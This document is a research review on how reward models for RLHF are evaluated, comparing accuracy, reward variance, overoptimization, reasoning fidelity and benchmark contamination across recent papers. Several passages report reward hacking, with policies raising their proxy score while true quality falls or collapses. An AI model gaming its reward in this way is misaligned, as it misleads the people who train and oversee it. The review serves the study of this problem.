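To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They trained five reward models on data in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts had on-policy responses, written by the starting policy. The other prompts kept off-policy responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order.

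| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Each reward model was then used to train the policy in three separate runs with RLOO, which takes less compute than PPO. After one pass through the prompts, the Pearson correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.834 for reward variance, −0.507 for off-policy accuracy and −0.283 for on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940. In the first couple of passes, training with an imperfect proxy even raised the true reward faster than training with the true reward.

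These correlations cover six reward models, and the negative signs are largely due to the squeezed one, which Razin and colleagues built to be slow despite perfect accuracy. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The published rank correlations imply that, without the squeezed model, the rank correlation with true gain is 0.6 for on-policy accuracy but still negative, at −0.3, for off-policy accuracy.

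The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward while staying closer to their starting point.

A second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, shows why variance alone isn't enough. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was also inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly. The reward model that gave the best true reward differed from policy to policy.

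None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, no matter how close together its scores are. This fits the RewardBench 2 results, where accuracy predicted best-of-n performance far better than PPO performance.

### Whether test responses should come from the policy

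Razin and colleagues warn that off-policy accuracy can be misleading. In their experiments, reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback responses but low accuracy on the policy's own were bad training signals. They tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises while its true quality falls. Wen and colleagues concluded instead that test responses don't have to come from the policy.

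Wen and colleagues built each test set from the responses of a single language model and calculated how well accuracy on that set predicted the outcome. For PPO, the policy's own responses gave the highest Spearman correlation, 0.648, compared with 0.527 to 0.603 for responses from three other models and 0.610 for RewardBench's original mixture. For best-of-n, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation, 0.644, compared with 0.680 to 0.703 for the other models and 0.753 for the original mixture. Many of these gaps are no larger than the reported spread between resampled test sets, around 0.04.

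The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Razin and colleagues used policy gradient training, and Wen's PPO results weakly agree with theirs. The reward models also differed. Wen's proxies were all trained on the same responses, with different numbers of flipped labels, so a proxy that is accurate on one language model's responses is probably accurate on another's. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training responses, and on-policy and off-policy accuracy moved in opposite directions, which makes the choice of test responses matter much more. Wen's best-of-n result still does not support the idea that on-policy test data is always better.

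Even on-policy accuracy describes only the starting policy if it is measured before training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) instead tracks reward quality during training by checking 25,600 of the policy's own samples per run against an answer key. Its reward gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one about 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for a simpler judge. Only part of this improvement carried over to the policy, because in some groups of samples neither reward provided much signal to learn from.

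### Using overoptimization to test the tests

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 14 public reward models to find out which kinds of test best show how a reward model behaves under optimization. They worked mainly on mathematics, where answers are right or wrong.

Kim and colleagues measured a quantity γ for each reward model using best-of-n sampling, with up to 1,024 responses to each problem in the MATH500 test. They fitted one curve to the proxy's reward and another to the true reward as optimization increased. γ is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. If γ is zero, the two rewards rise together. The larger γ is, the less reliably the proxy's score indicates real improvement. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, too many for routine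 use, so they looked for a test that predicts γ with less computation.

They tried 16 designs. For some of these, the table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that test scores explain, when answer correctness is the true reward.

| Correct and incorrect solutions in the test | Mistral-based policy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution, one from GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
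| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o, one from GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One rewritten solution, one from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten solution, nine from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three style variants of each (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three of each from random models, all correct ones must win | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The RewardBench design did badly partly because its correct and incorrect solutions look different. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), while step-by-step versions by GPT-4o averaged 407. A reward model can tell such solutions apart by length without checking the mathematics. Comparing more solutions helped when they came from different models, but restyling the same solution added little. This supports using solutions from several models rather than one. However, neither policy was among the single sources Kim and colleagues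 tried, so they didn't test on-policy responses directly.

The designs that best predicted γ weren't always the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² near 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while others exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Requiring every correct solution to beat every incorrect one worked better for best-of-n, and averaging over individual pairs worked better for PPO. Part of the gap probably exists because γ comes from best-of-n data. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should use γ as a check, not a target. The results for code and safety are weaker, with nine reward models and no PPO. In safety, the link between their test and the outcome was not significant by r², though the rank correlation exceeded 0.6.

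### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Razin's paper, analyses which errors slow policy gradient training. If a reward model misjudges a response but still scores it below the policy's current average, training will usually make that response less likely anyway, so the error does little damage. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes are similarly harmless.

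Underrating a mediocre response can even help training. A response gains probability according to both its score and how often the policy already writes it, so a common mediocre response can crowd out a rare excellent one. In one simulation, the best response earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and all others earned −1. The policy stalled on the mediocre response. When the researchers wrongly scored that response −1 too, the policy moved straight to the best one. They saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting rules at once. If one rule was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the policy following only that rule, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both rules could teach it both.

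Shang and colleagues turned this into a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

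These low figures come from a broader test than the Pythia experiment, so the correlation of 0.940 found there seems less likely to hold generally. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 also predicted the results markedly less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's training set.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two responses, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the choice. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

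Lai and colleagues then had Gemini-3-Pro write reference reasons for each test item and judge whether a reward model's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3, a set of expert-labelled comparisons, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In a typical mismatch, the model would correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply but give its bullet points as the reason.

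Their fidelity score counts an item as correct only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, it had a correlation of 0.947 with the policies' average results after RLHF, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. Much of that gap comes from RRM-32B, which had good accuracy but led to very poor results. Across the six other reward models whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations are about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. The fidelity score also ranks some of those six in the wrong order. Training Qwen3-14B for accuracy alone lowered its fidelity score from 44.5 to 40.1, but the resulting policy's average rose from 59.1 to 59.4. The same training raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity score from 39.5 to 40.4, but the policy's average fell from 58.1 to 57.6.

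In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with those of human experts. They broke each expert's explanation into separate points and counted how many the model also gave. Of the 19 language models tested, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. In one example, both correctly preferred the advertisements that kept to a length limit, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini praised the emojis and accepted the response's own claim to be short enough. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points.

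Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model to give the right verdict for the right reasons. Using it in RLHF improved the policy's creative writing results on the Arena Hard v2 test by 7%. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Neither check works for reward models that output only a number, including all ten in Wen's main experiment.

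## How the paper is cited, and whether leaderboards mislead practice

Researchers who cite the paper tend to rely on its finding that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies. Some omit the "weak positive correlation" between accuracy and policy performance that Wen and colleagues also reported.

### What citing papers say the finding was

Razin and colleagues cite Wen's paper, with two others, for the observation that more accurate reward models "do not necessarily yield stronger language models" after RLHF. This describes the result fairly and allows for a positive correlation. Their own experiment gave negative correlations, but they warn in a footnote that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares, and refer readers to Wen's and PPE's results.

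They also cite Wen's paper to justify using ArmoRM in place of human judges, listing it among seven papers that simulate human preferences with a model. This use doesn't depend on Wen's conclusion, but the two papers share a limitation, since neither research team asked people to judge the trained policies.

Razin and colleagues also cite Wen, less aptly, when they warn that accuracy may mislead if a benchmark's prompts or responses differ from those in the policy's training. Wen's PPO results support the warning about prompts, but Wen and colleagues didn't think test responses had to come from the policy.

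In the RewardBench 2 paper, Malik and colleagues describe Wen's work as exploring whether accuracy benchmarks correlate with downstream performance "at all", but they don't report what it found. A reader could easily take "at all" as doubt that any correlation exists. Kim and colleagues stay closer to Wen's wording, describing "a weak correlation" between existing benchmarks and policy performance.

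Of the papers that cite Wen, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a position paper from Bloomberg, changes the meaning most. It cites Wen and two other papers for "a lack of correlation" between reward models and the policies they train. This is wrong for Wen's paper, where both main correlations were clearly positive. Wen's use of the word "weak" probably encouraged the misreading.

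### A new benchmark for the "proxy gap"

Some researchers cite Wen for a problem that their own benchmark is meant to solve. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "proxy gap", the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. They argue that existing benchmarks measure general quality and ignore what individual users want.

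Ma and colleagues' benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote a "chosen" response that covers these points and a "rejected" one that avoids them. Human annotators gave the chosen responses about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues describe the two sets as equal in general quality.

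In the main test, reward models see neither the list nor the user's history, so they can beat chance only when a user's wishes overlap with what people generally like. Ma and colleagues explain the above-chance scores this way. The most accurate model was Gemini-3-Flash itself, at 75.9% in its best category. A high score therefore doesn't show that a reward model can adapt to a particular person.

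To check the benchmark against downstream results, they paired six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses and, separately, to train the policy with PPO. A larger Qwen model then graded the responses against each user's list. The table gives the Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades, with two parts of an older benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, for comparison.

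| Benchmark | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena part | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM part | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark "strongly correlates" with downstream quality, although its correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 are far below the ones Wen called weak. Ranking six reward models at random would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark did better on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, scoring above 0.9 compared with about 0.7 for the older tests, but that result also comes from only six models.

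They defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy figure comes from hundreds of questions and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Using many questions makes each score more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of reward models in the correlation. The policies answered the benchmark's own questions, and the judge used the same lists that had guided the chosen responses. This close match should favour a high correlation, which makes the low figures more surprising.

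### The case against one ranking for everyone

Based on their theorems, Razin and colleagues object to the "universal rankings" that current benchmarks produce, and call for evaluations that take the policy into account and measure more than accuracy.

Gehrmann reaches a similar view by noting that companies have different rules about which requests a model should refuse and what counts as offensive. A reward model that follows one company's rules well may score badly on a public benchmark with different rules. Gehrmann therefore questions the value of general benchmarks, and warns that companies may keep their best methods private because those methods are so closely tied to internal rules.

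Gehrmann argues more broadly that reward model research repeats mistakes from research on evaluation metrics, the programs that grade machine translations and summaries. In the 2010s, researchers trained text generators to score well on metrics that count overlapping words. The generators learned to produce clumsy text with high scores, an early case of reward hacking. Machine translation researchers have also long held yearly competitions to test metrics against human judgment.

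Gehrmann's citation analysis of up to 300 papers per field per year, from 2021 to 2025, suggests that the two fields rarely draw on each other. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers were to other reward model papers. These percentages are rough because Gehrmann identified the fields by keywords in titles and abstracts.

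Gehrmann also ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation items of a multilingual version of RewardBench. It scored 86% on translations from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, and nearly matched the best language model on English into German. It trailed GPT-4o by 12 points on German into English and by 18 on Chinese into English. These results are a good reason to include specialized metrics as a baseline, but they don't show that such metrics are better in general.

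Gehrmann's explanation for the gap between benchmarks and training is less convincing. Gehrmann says that RewardBench 2 ignores calibration (whether the size of a score difference is informative) and that its accuracy test resembles a ranking of whole systems. But the Ties section of RewardBench 2 does check the size of score differences, partly in response to Razin's work. The other sections test whether a reward model picks the best of four responses to one prompt, so they compare individual responses. Calibration error also did not predict the outcome in Wen's experiments.

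### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues accept much of the criticism but defend benchmarks as a first filter. They call good accuracy "a prerequisite" for strong RLHF training, but not sufficient. They think developers can use the ranking to choose a finished reward model for best-of-n. For PPO, they recommend that developers "take the recipe" of a top model and train their own version instead of downloading the model.

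A recipe here means the training data and settings, which the developer would apply to a model from the same lineage as the policy. The controlled experiments behind RewardBench 2 give some guidance on what to copy. Combining the Tulu and Skywork preference datasets gave better average accuracy than either alone for every base model tested. Training on the data twice sometimes helped too, although developers usually stop after one pass to avoid overfitting.

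The advice fits the lineage effect in the PPO results. But the top-ranked recipe isn't necessarily the best one to copy, because PPO results hardly differed among the reward models that matched the policy in lineage and prompts. A developer training such a matched reward model might have done just as well with a mid-ranked recipe.

Recipes don't transfer perfectly either, because the base model strongly affects some skills. In mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on Llama models ten times the size. A developer whose policy comes from a different model family can copy the training data and still get a different result.

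Practitioners often cannot copy a high-scoring model because its full training recipe is not public. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' table, 84.1, but its developers had not released the training data by July 2025, according to Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in fifth place, is proprietary.

### Signs of fitting to the tests

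A leaderboard becomes less useful if developers tune their models to it, which Malik and colleagues call "metric capture". Their evidence is that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agree less closely for public models than for models they trained themselves. This evidence is weak because their own models share training code and come from a small set of datasets, so one would expect more consistent scores from them anyway.

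Zhilin Wang, who led work on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, gives more direct evidence in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*. Nathan Lambert, who maintains RewardBench, found that an earlier Skywork model that had topped the benchmark was trained on data that overlapped with it. Skywork then released a version without the overlapping items. Wang also notes that the best RewardBench score rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% that December. Wang puts the realistic ceiling at about 95% because some labels are wrong, so further gains may reflect luck or overfitting.

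The second generation of Skywork models made Wang more suspicious. The flagship, trained on 40 million comparisons, scored 96% on RM-Bench, where the previous best was 86%, and 89% on RMB, up from 74%. Such consistent success seemed odd because scores on some of the benchmarks are barely correlated. In Skywork's own report, the correlation between scores on PPE's human votes and on RewardBench 2 was 0.03.

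Wang tested for overfitting using JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with checkable answers. In its knowledge section, every prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which response is correct. The flagship's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. After the change, the flagship did worse than a sister model trained on less data.

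The section has only 154 items, so the flagship's drop is about 21 answers, compared with seven to nine for the others. Wang calls the result suggestive but not proof of contamination. Developers might also have chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks without including any test items. In either case, a high score would be weaker evidence of how the reward model performs on new prompts.

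Wang argues that the current system rewards secrecy. Developers who publish their data let others check it for overlap, while those who release only the finished model face less scrutiny and may rank higher. Academic habits also help keep popular benchmarks in use. In the June review, Wang advises researchers writing a paper to consider a benchmark's popularity, because reviewers may ask for a well-known test.

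### What developers report now

Some recent papers still report average benchmark accuracy as their main result. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward model from NVIDIA and the University of Illinois that judges in two steps. It first picks the few criteria that matter most for a prompt, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. It then rereads both responses in light of those problems and chooses one. The larger version averaged 84.2 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 81.7 for the best earlier model, RRM-32B.

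Jiao and colleagues don't cite Wen or report training a policy with their reward model. They still argue that its accuracy justifies the extra computing time during policy training, because a noisier reward could destabilize the policy. The larger version of their model takes 15.9 seconds per comparison, about a thousand times as long as a small reward model that outputs only a score.

Results for other models in the same comparison give reason to doubt that argument. When Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B, the runner-up, for RLHF, the policy collapsed. PPE's experiment with human voters included six other models from the comparison. Of those six, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward have the highest averages, at 77.5 and 77.1, but voters rated their policies no better than the original Llama model. InternLM2-7B-Reward averages only 73.9, yet its policy was the best of the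 six. PPE used DPO and a single base model, so the order might differ with other training methods or base models.

Aiming for accuracy also influenced the design of Jiao and colleagues' model. They tried training it to predict how strongly people preferred one response to another, on a scale from −3 to 3. Accuracy fell, so they kept a simple reward for picking the right winner, reasoning that exact scores matter less if only the winner counts. That is true on these benchmarks, but policy gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Jiao and colleagues compared the two designs only by accuracy, so it is unclear which would train a better policy.

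Other recent papers do train policies. Lai and colleagues ran RLHF with their reward models in 2026, as did Wang, Liu and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues ran PPO to test their benchmark. In 2025, Zhilin Wang had the impression that most reward model papers included some downstream test, which made the lack of one in the Skywork report stand out.

Wang proposes that leaderboards label models by how much of their training developers disclose, and that some benchmarks keep their test data private. Another proposal is a standard test in which everyone trains the same policy with their own reward model. This would measure downstream performance directly, but Wang expects it to be very expensive. Using a small policy, as Ma and colleagues did, would cost less, though the results might not carry over to larger models.
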